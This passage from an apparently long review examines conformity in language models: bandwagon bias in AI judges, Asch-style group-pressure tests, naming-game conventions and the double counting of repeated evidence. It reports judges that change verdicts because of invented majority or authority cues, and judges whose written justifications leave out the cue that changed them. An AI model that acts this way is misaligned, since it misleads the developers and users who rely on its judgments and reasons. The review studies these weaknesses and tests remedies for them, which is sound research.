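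|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73 | 66 | 66 | 65 |
| Llama 3.3 | 74 | 37 | 55 | 56 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71 | 39 | 64 | 61 |
| R1-70b | 68 | 40 | 55 | 52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70 | 50 | 83 | 81 |

After reading the false claim, three of the judges scored worse on the preference data than the 50% that guessing would give. Llama 3.3 had the largest single drop, from 75% to 19% on the Emerton-DPO dataset.

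Reasoning seems to have somewhat reduced the bandwagon effect in two pairs of models that Wang and colleagues tested on preference data. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, lost 20 points, while DeepSeek-V3 lost 32. R1-70b, also a reasoning model, lost 28, while Llama 3.3 lost 37. However, GPT-4o lost only 7 points without reasoning. Wang and colleagues write that reasoning models "tend to be more vulnerable" to the effect, but these results don't support that claim.

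The factual results rule out an effect of that size, but they are too noisy to show much else. With no claim in the prompt, DeepSeek-R1 got 76% of the chemistry questions right in this experiment and between 91% and 95% in the paper's other three experiments. That variation is larger than any change the majority claim produced on factual questions. The history and psychology figures for both reasoning models are also identical in every column, which looks like a copying error. Because the factual questions had ten options and the preference items only two, the experiment can't show whether the factual content or the format caused the results to differ.

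Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, made a more direct comparison by running one small model, Qwen 3 4B, with and without reasoning. When the prompt claimed that 90% of people preferred one answer, the model's verdicts were 86.6% consistent without reasoning and 91.8% consistent with it. When the prompt instead included an irrelevant sentence about volunteering at an animal shelter, the figures were 89.2% without reasoning and 93.8% with it. The two improvements are about the same size, so reasoning seems to make this judge steadier in general, not more resistant to majorities in particular.

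### What the written reasoning shows

Wang and colleagues publish one shortened and annotated example of DeepSeek-R1 changing its judgment. The model compares two answers to a question about what a character named Corelli has a passion for. It first writes that both answers contain the same facts, then treats the claim that 90% of people prefer answer A as a sign that it has missed something. After comparing them again, it writes that A gives more context, and it chooses A.

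Wang and colleagues describe this as a "sophisticated cognitive transformation" that mirrors how people respond to social pressure. A simpler description is that the model used the claim as evidence, which Deutsch and Gerard called informational influence. The two answers in the example are also nearly equal, so even a careful judge might let other people's preferences decide. The example therefore can't show how the model comes to reject a clearly better answer.

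A judge's written reasoning also doesn't reliably show what changed its verdict. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), judges' verdicts shifted when the answers carried invented labels about who had written them or when, but none of the justifications mentioned the labels. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports that judges often changed verdicts without acknowledging the cue, and that the shifts were larger for creative writing than for factual explanations. A judge may therefore follow a majority without mentioning it, although DeepSeek-R1 did mention the majority in the Corelli example.

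### Judges from 2026

The judges in the CoBBLEr and Malberg tests are now several generations old. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested five models from 2026: OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. They used 439 questions from an earlier benchmark called CALM, and each question had a better and a worse answer. They told the models in the prompt that 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of people preferred the worse answer.

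A judge can give a different verdict when it gets the same prompt again, so not every change is due to the claim. Lukassen and colleagues therefore sent each original prompt twice and subtracted the rate at which verdicts changed between the two. If a claim changes 10% of verdicts and repetition alone changes 3%, the claim's effect is 7 percentage points. They call a judge biased only if this difference is reliably above 5 points.

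In the same study, Lukassen and colleagues tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Several sided with the alleged majority, and as a group they were more biased than the 2026 language models across the full set of tests. Typed decision models cost 37 times less to run, so developers may well use them for large volumes of judging.

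A judge that can check the evidence may still defer to a false cue. The judges in *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) could inspect the results of a task. In one case, a judge confirmed that a database migration had moved all 200 rows but still marked it as a failure because of an earlier "expert" remark. The judge deferred to an authority rather than a majority, so this isn't a bandwagon effect, but it suggests that access to the facts may not be enough to prevent one.

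### Changing the prompt

Sumita and colleagues tried three additions to the CoBBLEr prompt. The table shows the resulting bandwagon scores.

| Added instruction | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.524 | 0.214 |
| Give a reason for the verdict | 0.368 | 0.165 |
| Be aware of the bandwagon effect | 0.260 | 0.142 |
| Answer as most people would | 0.955 | 0.255 |

The warning worked best, halving GPT-3.5's score, but a developer has to know which bias to name. The instruction to answer as most people would comes from research on crowdsourcing, where it is meant to reduce workers' individual biases. It backfired here because the prompt had just told the judge what most people thought, so obeying the instruction meant following the statistic.

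Wang and colleagues tested a warning that told the judge to form its own judgment first, a general request to check its reasoning for bias, and five worked examples of ignoring a misleading cue. They tested all three on one preference dataset, Truthy-DPO, and on the chemistry questions. The table shows the five judges' average accuracy in percent.

| Condition | Truthy-DPO | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
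| No majority claim | 64 | 50 |
| False majority claim | 47 | 50 |
| False claim, with a warning | 66 | 48 |
| False claim, with a request to check for bias | 57 | 58 |
| False claim, with worked examples | 74 | 54 |

Worked examples seem to be the best remedy for preference data, where they raised accuracy to 74%. That is ten points above what the same judges achieved with no majority claim, though removing a bias should only return accuracy to that baseline. One likely reason for the extra gain is that the majority was wrong in every test item and in the worked example printed in the paper, so a judge could score well by learning to pick whichever answer the majority rejected. That would be a snob effect, and it would make the judge less accurate when the majority was right. A fair test of these remedies would include both true and false majority claims.

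On the chemistry questions, worked examples raised Llama 3.3's accuracy from 43% to 81%, even though it had scored only 35% with no claim in the prompt, while GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 43% to 30%. Truthy-DPO was also the preference dataset where the false claim reduced accuracy least, so it is unclear how well any of the three remedies would work on a dataset like Emerton-DPO.

### When following the majority is a mistake

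A judge model that sides with a mistaken majority on a factual question gets the answer wrong. But no fact settles which of two poems is better, and what most readers prefer may be part of what "better" means. A developer who wants a judge to predict people's preferences could reasonably want it to consider a poll.

A judge should weigh a majority claim by how often such claims identify the better answer. Suppose a judge's own reading gives System Square a 70% chance of being better, or odds of 7 to 3. The prompt then includes a claim that most people prefer System Star. If such claims identify the better answer nine times out of ten, independently of the judge's reading, the claim multiplies the odds for Star by 9. The odds become 27 to 7 in favour of Star, a 79% chance, and the judge should switch. If such claims identify the better answer only half the time, they carry no information,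 and the judge should stay with Square.

The statistic in CoBBLEr supports each answer equally often, so it carries no information, while Wang and colleagues and Lukassen and colleagues used claims that always support the worse answer. A judge cannot infer this from a single prompt, so changing its verdict is not always irrational, especially when the answers are close. Lukassen and colleagues found that most of their cues mainly flipped verdicts about which the typed decision models were already uncertain, which is when a sensible reader would be most open to other opinions.

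Much of the models' behaviour in CoBBLEr was mistaken even by this generous standard. Vicuna kept choosing an answer that supposedly nobody preferred. ChatGPT responded to the number correctly but gave it far too much weight. Some pairs matched an answer from GPT-4 with one from a much weaker model, yet in 86% of pairs one invented sentence was enough to decide the verdict in either direction.

Even where quality is a matter of taste, a judge is more useful if it ignores the reported majority. A developer who already has a reliable poll learns nothing from a judge that repeats it. If the poll is false, or comes from whoever wrote one of the answers, the judge's agreement makes the poll look independently confirmed. A developer who wants popularity to count can combine a poll with an independent verdict afterwards, but can't easily separate the two once the judge has mixed them.

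## Do models give up correct answers when others agree on a wrong one?

In a conformity test, the model sees each of the other participants' answers before giving its own, whereas the judge models read only a single sentence about what most people prefer. Many models give up correct answers in conformity tests, especially on hard questions, though how often they do so ranges from almost never to nearly always. The newest models, tested in October 2026, ignored clearly unsuitable answers but often switched between plausible ones.

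### Asch's design in text

*Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaced Asch's lines with written questions. It tested versions of Llama 3, Mistral v0.3, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model first answered a question alone, then answered it again in a dialogue after one to nine other participants had all given the same wrong answer. For factual questions, the study used only those the model had answered correctly alone.

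Conformity and resistance are measured only on the questions a model answers correctly alone. The conformity level is the share of these questions on which the model switches to the group's wrong answer, and the resistance level is the share on which it keeps its own. Suppose a model answers 120 of 200 questions correctly alone. When six others agree on a wrong answer to each of those 120, it keeps its answer on 78, adopts the group's on 36, and gives a third answer on 6. Its conformity level is 36/120 = 30%, and its resistance level is 78/120 = 65%.

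All the models conformed to some degree, and they generally conformed more as the group grew. They also conformed on political opinion questions, all of which the researchers kept because none has a correct answer.

To test whether a long dialogue confuses a model even when nobody in it agrees, Zhu and colleagues had the other participants give varied answers picked at random. Llama 3's accuracy then barely changed as more participants joined, whereas it fell sharply when they were unanimous. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) checked which answers models switched to, using 23 open models with 14 to 70 billion weights. When models abandoned an answer on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, they switched to the group's answer 84% of the time. On questions without listed options,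 they did so 88% of the time. Models that were merely confused would have switched to a wider range of answers.

### Group size, difficulty and tone

Hussain and Nielbo varied what the other participants did on three sets of questions: MMLU, the much harder science questions of GPQA, and SimpleQA, which asks for free-text answers about obscure facts. The table shows the percentage of correct answers that models gave up for the group's answer, averaged over the 23 models. The unanimous groups had four members.

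| What the others did | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One participant gave a wrong answer | 11.2 | 36.5 | 42.5 |
| A majority gave it, one gave the right answer | 15.3 | 46.0 | 54.9 |
| All gave it | 22.8 | 54.8 | 71.0 |
| All gave it and said they were certain | 18.6 | 48.2 | 58.3 |
| All gave it with a short reason | 24.9 | 54.9 | 74.2 |

One other respondent giving a wrong answer had about half the effect of four on MMLU, and more than half on the other two sets. In Asch's experiments on people, one opponent hardly mattered. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) gives his error rates as 2.8% with one opponent, 12.8% with two and 33.3% with three, after which adding more made little difference. The comparison is not quite fair to the models, because Asch's subjects could see the right answer. A person who was unsure of an obscure date might well be swayed by one other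 person.

The difficulty of a question affects conformity at least as much as the number of others who agree. Llama 3 conformed more in subjects where it was less accurate. Zhu and colleagues found a correlation of −0.777 between its accuracy and its conformity across the 57 MMLU subjects. Hussain and Nielbo found a correlation of −0.92 when they averaged over their 23 models. People also conform more when a judgment is harder, as Asch found when he made the lines he asked them to compare closer in length.

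Lucky guesses explain part of this pattern. A model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, and these guesses count as correct answers that the group can overturn. To limit this, Hussain and Nielbo looked only at correct answers that a model had also kept when one participant gave a wrong answer. When four participants did so, models still gave up 14.7% of these answers on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA. These rates are probably too low, since the filter also removes answers that a model knew but gave up when just one participant disagreed.

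Zhu and colleagues measured the models' confidence more directly, using the probability each model gave its chosen option when it answered alone. Confidence was reliably higher on questions where a model never conformed at any group size than on questions where it conformed at least once.

Two studies disagree on whether models conform more when the others sound confident. In Zhu and colleagues' test, conversational phrasing ("I think it is Kings") raised conformity in all four models compared with the bare answer, and confident phrasing raised it too. Hesitant phrasing lowered it in Gemma 2 and Llama 3 but raised it in Mistral and Qwen2. The result for confident phrasing is consistent with psychologists' finding that confident speakers sway people more. But in Hussain and Nielbo's test, a group that claimed certainty was less persuasive than one that just gave its answer, on every set of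 questions and in at least 21 of the 23 models. Hussain and Nielbo used only one wording for each condition, and their models were larger and mostly newer than Zhu's, so either the wording or the models could explain the disagreement.

### How the rates compare with Asch's

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, compared 12 open models, with 3 to 72 billion weights, to Asch's human participants. They asked each model nine kinds of question that it had already answered correctly alone, this time after seven scripted participants had given the same wrong answer. The models adopted that answer 13.3% of the time on average, compared with about 32% for the people in Asch's first published experiment (1951). Telling the models to reason before answering reduced the rate to 6.7%.

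Conformity varied widely between models. Llama-3.2-3B conformed 40.8% of the time, and no other model exceeded 16.9%. One of the nine tasks was a text version of Asch's own, with lines drawn as rows of equals signs. Five of the 12 models exceeded the human conformity rate on it. All five had 8 billion weights or fewer, and models of that size often misjudged the lines even when they saw no other answers. The task was hard for these models but trivially easy for people, so it doesn't test the same thing in both.

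Size seems to help mainly because larger models know more answers. Soffer and colleagues found no reliable correlation between size and conformity when models answered without reasoning. Hussain and Nielbo found none either, although conformity rates on MMLU ranged from 1.8% to 83.7% across their models. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), Qwen3.5-4B gave in 8% of the time, Qwen3.6-27B 39%, and a Llama model 90%.

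Models differ most clearly from people in how little a single ally reduces their conformity. In Asch's experiment, one other participant giving the right answer cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. In Soffer and colleagues' test, models' average conformity went from 13.3% to 14.1%, not a reliable change. Models with at least 27 billion weights conformed slightly less with one ally and almost never with four. Smaller models mostly kept giving the wrong answer until the right one had about as many supporters. Hussain and Nielbo found a larger benefit, as the table above shows, but their dissenter cut conformity on MMLU by only a third, compared with more than four fifths in Asch's experiment.

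Conformity also depends on who the others are. When Soffer and colleagues told a model that it belonged to "Group Blue", it followed a wrong majority from Group Blue 16.4% of the time and one from Group Green 4.2% of the time. In a 1990 experiment by Abrams and colleagues, people also conformed more with their own group (58% of the time) than with another (8%). A group's colour has no bearing on whether its answer is right, so a model that only weighed evidence would have ignored it.

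### Groups with a track record

Asch's subjects heard the same people answer again and again. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, built this history into a benchmark called BenchForm. It has 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions and seven agents: the model under test and six others with scripted answers. They tested 11 models, first alone and then in four kinds of group:

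- Correct Guidance: the six others give the right answer in a single round.
- Wrong Guidance: they give the same wrong answer in a single round.
- Trust: they answer correctly in several earlier rounds, then give a wrong answer in the last.
- Doubt: they answer wrongly in the earlier rounds, then give the right answer in the last.

The prompt does not mark the earlier answers as right or wrong, so the model can discount the group only if it detects the mistakes. For the last three kinds of group, Weng and colleagues define the conformity rate as the percentage of questions that the model got right alone but wrong in the group. Unlike Zhu and colleagues' measure, this rate counts any wrong answer, including those the group didn't give.

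| Model | Wrong Guidance | Trust | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-27B | 39.7 | 28.4 | 66.1 |
| Llama3-70B | 14.7 | 44.4 | 69.9 |
| Qwen2-72B | 28.9 | 30.5 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 24.4 | 37.9 | 26.6 |
| Llama3.1-405B | 10.0 | 15.3 | 43.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 95.3 | 79.4 | 27.5 |

The name "conformity rate" is misleading for Doubt because the group has just given the right answer, so a model that answers wrongly is disagreeing with the group. Llama3-70B did this on 69.9% of the questions it could answer alone, apparently because the group's earlier mistakes had discredited its new answer. Qwen2-7B followed almost any group, so it did much better than Llama3-70B under Doubt but very badly under Wrong Guidance.

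The Trust condition is closer to ordinary conformity. Llama3-70B went wrong three times as often under Trust as under Wrong Guidance, and the rate under Trust rose from 33.9% after one earlier round to 44.4% after five. Relying more on people who have been right before is sensible, but here it led the model to abandon answers it could work out alone.

Weng and colleagues then split the group while keeping its size at six. When the majority shrank from six to three, Llama3-70B's rate under Doubt fell from 69.9% to 32.6%. They describe this as weaker peer pressure, but under Doubt, the three who split off had been right in the earlier rounds and now gave a wrong answer. The model therefore kept the right answer more often even though only three participants, all with a bad record, still supported it. This may be because the earlier rounds no longer contained only mistakes.

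For Qwen2-72B, adding a single dissenter raised the rate from 30.0% to 39.9%. Weng and colleagues report this result under Trust, although 30.0% is the model's rate under Doubt in their main results. The dissenter's record could explain the increase in either case. Under Trust, the dissenter alone gives the right answer after being wrong in every earlier round, while under Doubt it gives a wrong answer after always being right. A model that relied on participants' records would go wrong more often in both cases. Asch's ally had no such history of mistakes, so this result doesn't show that Qwen2-72B and people react in opposite ways to an ordinary ally.

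The researchers also asked two models to explain answers that the group had swayed. Llama3-70B acknowledged the group's influence in 160 of 254 cases, and Qwen2-72B in only 7 of 260. Both figures could depend as much on how readily each model accepts criticism as on what changed its answer.

### Remedies and their cost

Zhu and colleagues proposed two remedies. The first, Devil's Advocate, adds a participant who gives a different wrong answer, which breaks the group's unanimity without revealing the correct answer. It clearly reduced conformity in Gemma 2 and Llama 3, and had less effect on Mistral and Qwen2, which conformed less to begin with. For Llama 3, it worked as well on opinions as on facts, whereas Allen and Levine found in 1969 that dissent reduces people's conformity less on matters of opinion.

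Question Distillation, the second remedy, replaces the list of answers with one sentence, such as "All participants before you have chosen B". The idea came from the model's attention scores, which indicate how heavily it draws on each earlier part of the text. On a question about neural networks, Llama 3's attention concentrated on the repeated letter B, and the model answered B. When the summary replaced the list, the model attended less to B and answered correctly. Conformity also fell substantially across the wider tests. The attention evidence is weak, since it covers a single question and a high score doesn't prove that a piece of text caused the answer. But the summary conveys the same number of opinions with fewer copies of the letter, so the drop in conformity suggests that repeated wording adds to the effect.

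Weng and colleagues tried telling models to be independent thinkers (Empowered Persona) and asking them to double-check their answers (Reflection). They measured success by the independence rate, the share of questions a model answers correctly alone that it also answers correctly under both Trust and Doubt. Reflection raised Llama3-70B's rate from 28.6% to 68.5%, while the persona raised it to 40.0%. But Reflection increased Qwen2-72B's errors under Trust from 30.5% to 45.0%.

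A model could score perfectly on resistance by ignoring everyone, so Hussain and Nielbo also measured receptivity, the share of a model's wrong answers that it corrects when the others agree on the right one. They retested all four remedies with a single prompt each and added two of their own. The table shows the change on MMLU in percentage points.

| Remedy | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|
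| Devil's Advocate | +1.5 | −3.7 |
| Question Distillation | +5.1 | −5.8 |
| Empowered Persona | +4.5 | −9.5 |
| Reflection | +7.9 | −15.3 |
| Decide on the merits | +4.9 | −10.7 |
| Reason step by step first | +2.6 | +2.2 |

Devil's Advocate had no reliable effect on resistance, though resistance fell in 14 of the 23 models. A dissenter seems to help these models by supplying the right answer, which a second wrong answer can't do.

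Reflection raises resistance the most but lowers receptivity by about twice as much, so it is worth using only if the model is right and the group wrong at least twice as often as the reverse. An instruction to stand firm doesn't help a model determine whether it or the group is right, but reasoning can if the model is able to work out the answer. In mathematics and the physical sciences, reasoning raised resistance from 70.7% to 77.9% and receptivity from 62.9% to 72.5%. In subjects that depend on recall, it changed neither reliably. Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects this way after seeing some of the results, though a rater who knew nothing of the study sorted 56 of the 57 subjects the same way.

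### Opinions under graded pressure

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, tested how much disagreement it takes to change a model's answer to a question of opinion. They told Gemini 1.5 Flash that it had previously answered "Yes" or "No" to a question about green energy, mandatory vaccination or responsible AI, and that some percentage of its ten peers had answered the opposite. The model then gave a final answer.

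The chance that a model switched its answer stayed low while few peers disagreed, rose steeply over a narrow range, and then levelled off. A model that just followed the majority would switch at 50% disagreement. Gemini usually switched only above 70%, so it gave extra weight to the answer it had supposedly given before. GPT-4o mini, which the researchers tested on only one topic with one style of question, switched at 40% to 50%.

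The threshold also depended on the direction of the change. The table shows how much disagreement made Gemini switch half the time on green energy.

| Kind of question | From "Yes" to "No" | From "No" to "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 84.9% | 63.1% |
| Opinions | 80.1% | 61.9% |
| Intentions | 76.5% | 84.0% |
| Beliefs | 68.9% | 68.1% |
| Attitudes | 62.9% | 92.5% |

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert compare the asymmetry to human negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight. But the two columns average almost the same, 75% and 74%, so the model shows no general bias toward "No". It may have had a preferred answer to each kind of question. The attitude questions ask about feelings, as in "Is your feeling toward green energy positive because of its financial benefits?", and a chatbot that tends to deny having feelings would lean toward "No". The researchers assigned the first answer and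 report no condition without it, so the experiment can't show whether the asymmetry comes from the model's own preferences or from a bias in how it responds to others. The prompt also told the model to take its peers' responses into account, so some of the movement is just the model following instructions.

Small differences in threshold can decide a group's outcome. In simulated networks of 100 agents answering that question about feelings, an 80% "No" majority converted the "Yes" minority in every run, but an 80% "Yes" majority never converted the "No" minority when every agent could see all the others. This fits Gemini's thresholds on the question, which were about 55% disagreement to move to "No" and 95% to move to "Yes".

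### Current frontier models

*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six recent models: GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon. The test used ten sentences, each with a missing word, because predicting words is as easy for a language model as judging lines is for a person. Each model filled each blank 100 times. For a sentence about the destruction of a rainforest, GPT-6 Luna's most frequent word was "relentless".

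The researchers then offered the model two candidate words and two fillers, again 100 times. In the group condition, 1, 2, 5 or 10 other participants all chose whichever of the two candidates the model had picked less often alone. With ten participants, the average shift toward the group's word depended on the pair:

- 49 percentage points when both were words that the model had often written itself.
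- 30 points when the model's favourite competed with a word of similar meaning that it had never written.
- 24 points when the unwritten word had a partly different meaning.
- 0 points when it had a very different meaning.

A single participant produced a shift of 22 points for the first kind of pair. The effect grew as the number of participants rose to five, then changed by less than three points between five and ten. People show a similar plateau, but at a slightly smaller group size. For the first kind of pair, Claude Opus 5.5 shifted least, by 33 points, and Gemini 3.8 Flash shifted most, by 73.

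A model that makes a large shift from one good word to another isn't giving up a correct answer, because both words fit the sentence and the model had used both. A word with a very different meaning is the closest match to Asch's mismatched line, and no model shifted by more than 2 points on average in any pair that included one. Asch's subjects went along with an obvious mistake about a third of the time, so these models look much more independent than people on easy questions. The experiment didn't include hard factual questions, the kind on which older models gave in most.

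### When no answer is correct

*Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a naming game with no correct answer. Twenty-four agents choose among three meaningless labels, such as "fmhja". In each step, one agent says a label to another, which remembers the last 20 labels it has heard. The prompt doesn't ask the agents to agree, but they eventually settle on one label.

Each group had equal numbers of a large, a medium and a small model from the same family, and each model's agents started with memories full of that model's own label. In all seven families, which included GPT-5, Claude and Gemini models, the strongest model's label won most often. With two models and two labels, the stronger model's label won 67% of games for GPT-5 and 81% for Claude, where chance is 50%. When three models of about the same size came from different families, their labels won 39%, 36%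 and 25% of games, fairly close to the one third expected by chance.

Minegishi and colleagues explain this with an equation for how a label spreads:

dxₖ/dτ = xₖ (wₖxₖ − Σ wₗxₗ²)

Here xₖ is the share of label k in what the agents say, and wₖ is the strength of the model that started with it. The sum runs over all the labels, and one unit of τ is the time it takes to replace an agent's whole memory. For the three Gemma 4 models, they estimated strengths of 3.44, 3.19 and 2.52. If each label starts with a share of one third, the sum is (3.44 + 3.19 + 2.52)/9 = 1.017, and the initial rates of change are:

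- large model's label: ⅓ × (3.44/3 − 1.017) = +0.043
- medium model's label: ⅓ × (3.19/3 − 1.017) = +0.016
- small model's label: ⅓ × (2.52/3 − 1.017) = −0.059

A small advantage then grows, because a label spreads faster as its share increases. The large Gemma model's label won 78% of the games. The researchers estimated the strengths from these same games, so the match between strength and winning doesn't independently test the explanation.

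A model with high strength says the most common label in its memory at a rate even higher than that label's share of the memory. Minegishi and colleagues suspect that high strength comes from larger models' greater skill at picking up patterns in their context. The stronger model wins because it follows the majority in its memory more consistently, and that majority is at first its own label. This is compatible with the finding that many large models resist the group more than smaller ones do on factual questions, where they can draw on what they know. Human groups also settle on arbitrary conventions, which a committed minority can overturn, but the study did not run its game with people.

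## Can models tell independent agreement from repetition?

Five articles that agree are much weaker evidence if four of them copied the fifth than if five reporters investigated separately. Models often miss this difference. In tests on small open models, adding copies of a passage swayed answers nearly as much as adding separate passages on the same side. Two of the strongest models of 2026 weighed related reports almost perfectly when the prompt stated exactly how they depended on each other. But GPT-5.5 counted two papers about one clinical trial as independent support, even though it could tell that they came from the same trial.

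The problem matters most in retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches for documents and adds them to a model's context before the model answers. Ten of the retrieved web pages may repeat the same press release.

### When it makes sense to follow the numbers

Suppose two answers are equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1, and a report that is right 70% of the time supports the first answer. The report multiplies the odds by 70/30, or 7/3. Three independent reports that agree multiply them three times:

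(7/3)³ = 343/27 ≈ 12.7

Odds of 12.7 to 1 are a probability of 343/370, or about 93%. Reports are independent in this sense if a mistake in one doesn't make a mistake in another more likely, whichever answer is true. A copy repeats the original whether the original is right or wrong, so it doesn't change the odds. One report that appears three times therefore leaves the probability at 70%.

This gives a standard for calling a shift a bias. If a model moves from 70% to 93% after seeing two copies of a report it has already read, it has counted the same evidence three times. But if the two additional reports are independent, a model that stays at 70% has ignored evidence. The same shift can be right or wrong, so a test has to specify where the reports came from.

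Readers often don't know whether reports are independent. Suppose three reports are equally likely to be independent or to be copies of one. The chance that all three support the right answer is then (0.343 + 0.7)/2 = 0.52, and the chance that all three support the wrong one is (0.027 + 0.3)/2 = 0.16. If the reports match, the probability that they are right is about 76%, much closer to the 70% for copies than to the 93% for independent reports. Agreement is also a sign of copying, because copies always match and independent reports often don't.

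Many reports are only partly independent. Two journalists who interview the same witness share the witness's mistakes but can also make their own. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how much evidence such reports provide. In their setup, a source forms a view that may be wrong and then sends three reports, each of which may garble that view. Each report is right 65% of the time. Dependence is the correlation between the correctness of two reports from the same source. The table shows how many independent reports three agreeing reports from one source are worth. The last column shows the result of updating from even odds by that amount.

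| Dependence | Second report adds | Third report adds | Total value | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3.000 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 0.527 | 0.176 | 1.702 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 0.243 | 0.031 | 1.274 | 69% |
| 1 (copies) | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 65% |

Even mild dependence between reports removes most of the value of a third report. But the reports together still provide more evidence than one report unless they are completely dependent, so a rule that counts each source only once is too strict except for copies.

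### Repetition against a more credible source

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested whether repetition can outweigh a source's credibility. They used 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion weights, from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. The 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts were about fictional people, buildings, organisations and other entities, so no model could know the answers from training. Each prompt showed two tables that differed in one fact, such as a person's nationality, and asked the model to choose between the two versions.

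The researchers attributed the tables to invented government agencies, newspapers, private individuals or social media users. They measured source preference as the probability a model gave to an answer with the sources named, minus its probability for the same answer without the sources named. Suppose a model gives an answer a probability of 50% when the prompt names no sources, and 62% when a government agency supports it and a social media user supports the alternative. Its preference for the government agency is 12 percentage points. Schuster and colleagues averaged this preference over all the pairs, with the tables in both orders.

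Every model favoured a table with a named source over one without. In the models' combined ranking, government came first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual.

In 2024, Jin and colleagues and Xie and colleagues both found that models tend to follow the majority when documents conflict. But an answer given by two documents out of three has more supporters and also appears more often in the context. To separate the two, Schuster and colleagues later tested a government table against three kinds of support from social media. The table below shows how far each kind moved the source preference from its value with one table on each side, averaged over the 13 models.

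| Support from social media | Shift in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with their own copy of the table | 33.90 |
| Two users, named together above a single table | 6.17 |
| One user, whose table appears twice | 30.04 |

When one user's table appeared twice, all 13 models switched from the government's answer to the user's. This is a bias by the Bayesian standard, because repeating a user's table adds no evidence. Two different users might have found the fact separately, so some response to a second user is reasonable, but the second user added only about 4 points when the table appeared twice and about 6 points when it appeared once. Most of the apparent deference to a majority in this test is therefore a response to repeated text. The 6-point figure may be slightly too low, since a model could overlook a second name in a heading.

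The reversal is less dramatic than it sounds for at least one model, Gemma-3-4B, which initially preferred the government to social media by only 3.4 points, so a small effect was enough to change its order. Repetition also made most models favour a table with no source over one with a named source, and its effect was larger when neither table had a source. Credibility therefore still had some effect, but less than repetition did.

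Schuster and colleagues compare this result to the illusory truth effect, although their models chose between conflicting answers instead of rating the truth of a claim they had seen earlier. The models also had to answer without writing out their reasoning first. In a separate check, the researchers let the models reply that the question couldn't be answered. Most rarely did so, and the ranking of sources was the same for 11 of the 13 models, but this check didn't include repeated tables.

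### Copies, labelled copies and separate sources

Repetition could be a useful shortcut if models gave separate sources much more weight than copies. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, compared the effects of copies and separate sources using real text. They used 101 claims with evidence that crowd workers had sorted, and 138 questions on which web pages disagree. At baseline, the model read two passages for one side and one for the other, then chose "Yes" or "No". The researchers then either included the single passage four times or included it once with three different passages on the same side.

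In another condition, Liu and colleagues gave the copies matching labels and told the model to count passages with the same label as one. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often each model chose the strengthened side than at baseline. The figures for labelled copies combine two differences that the researchers report.

| Model | Evidence | Four copies | Four labelled copies | Four separate passages |
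|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Sorted | 41.8 | 45.3 | 44.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sorted | 43.3 | 37.6 | 48.3 |
| Phi-4-mini | Sorted | 14.1 | 12.9 | 14.9 |
| Mistral-7B | Sorted | 49.0 | 38.4 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Web | 31.9 | 34.4 | 40.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Web | 34.1 | 38.1 | 42.2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Web | 9.2 | 9.2 | 9.6 |
| Mistral-7B | Web | 37.1 | 26.8 | 53.4 |

Copies had between 69% and 96% of the effect of separate passages. The comparison isn't perfect, because pages with different addresses may draw on the same original source, and the three new passages may have been less persuasive than the first. But the copies should have had no effect, and they moved every model by at least 9 points.

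Labelling the copies and including the instruction reduced the copies' effect by at least 5 points in only three of the eight cases. This worked best for Mistral-7B on web pages, where it removed about a quarter of the effect. In two cases, it reliably increased the effect.

A further test used 47 factual questions. Two records with different origins supported the right answer, and a single false record appeared either once or eight times. The extra copies lowered Phi-4-mini's accuracy by 27.0 points and Qwen3-8B's by a negligible 1.4. Adding labels and the count-once rule lowered Phi-4-mini's accuracy by another 7.0 points. These models seem to have had trouble reading the labels. When Liu and colleagues asked three of them whether two records shared an origin, the models answered correctly only 50% to 59% of the time.

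Larger and newer models do much better with verbatim repetition. For *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) wrote short scenarios in which sources disagree about a fact, such as where an object is. For one side, they first repeated a report, then attributed the repetition to another speaker who was passing on the same observation, and finally gave that speaker a separate observation. The table shows how many percentage points each step added to the share of scenarios in which the model chose that side.

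| Model | Same report repeated | Another speaker, same observation | Separate observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |
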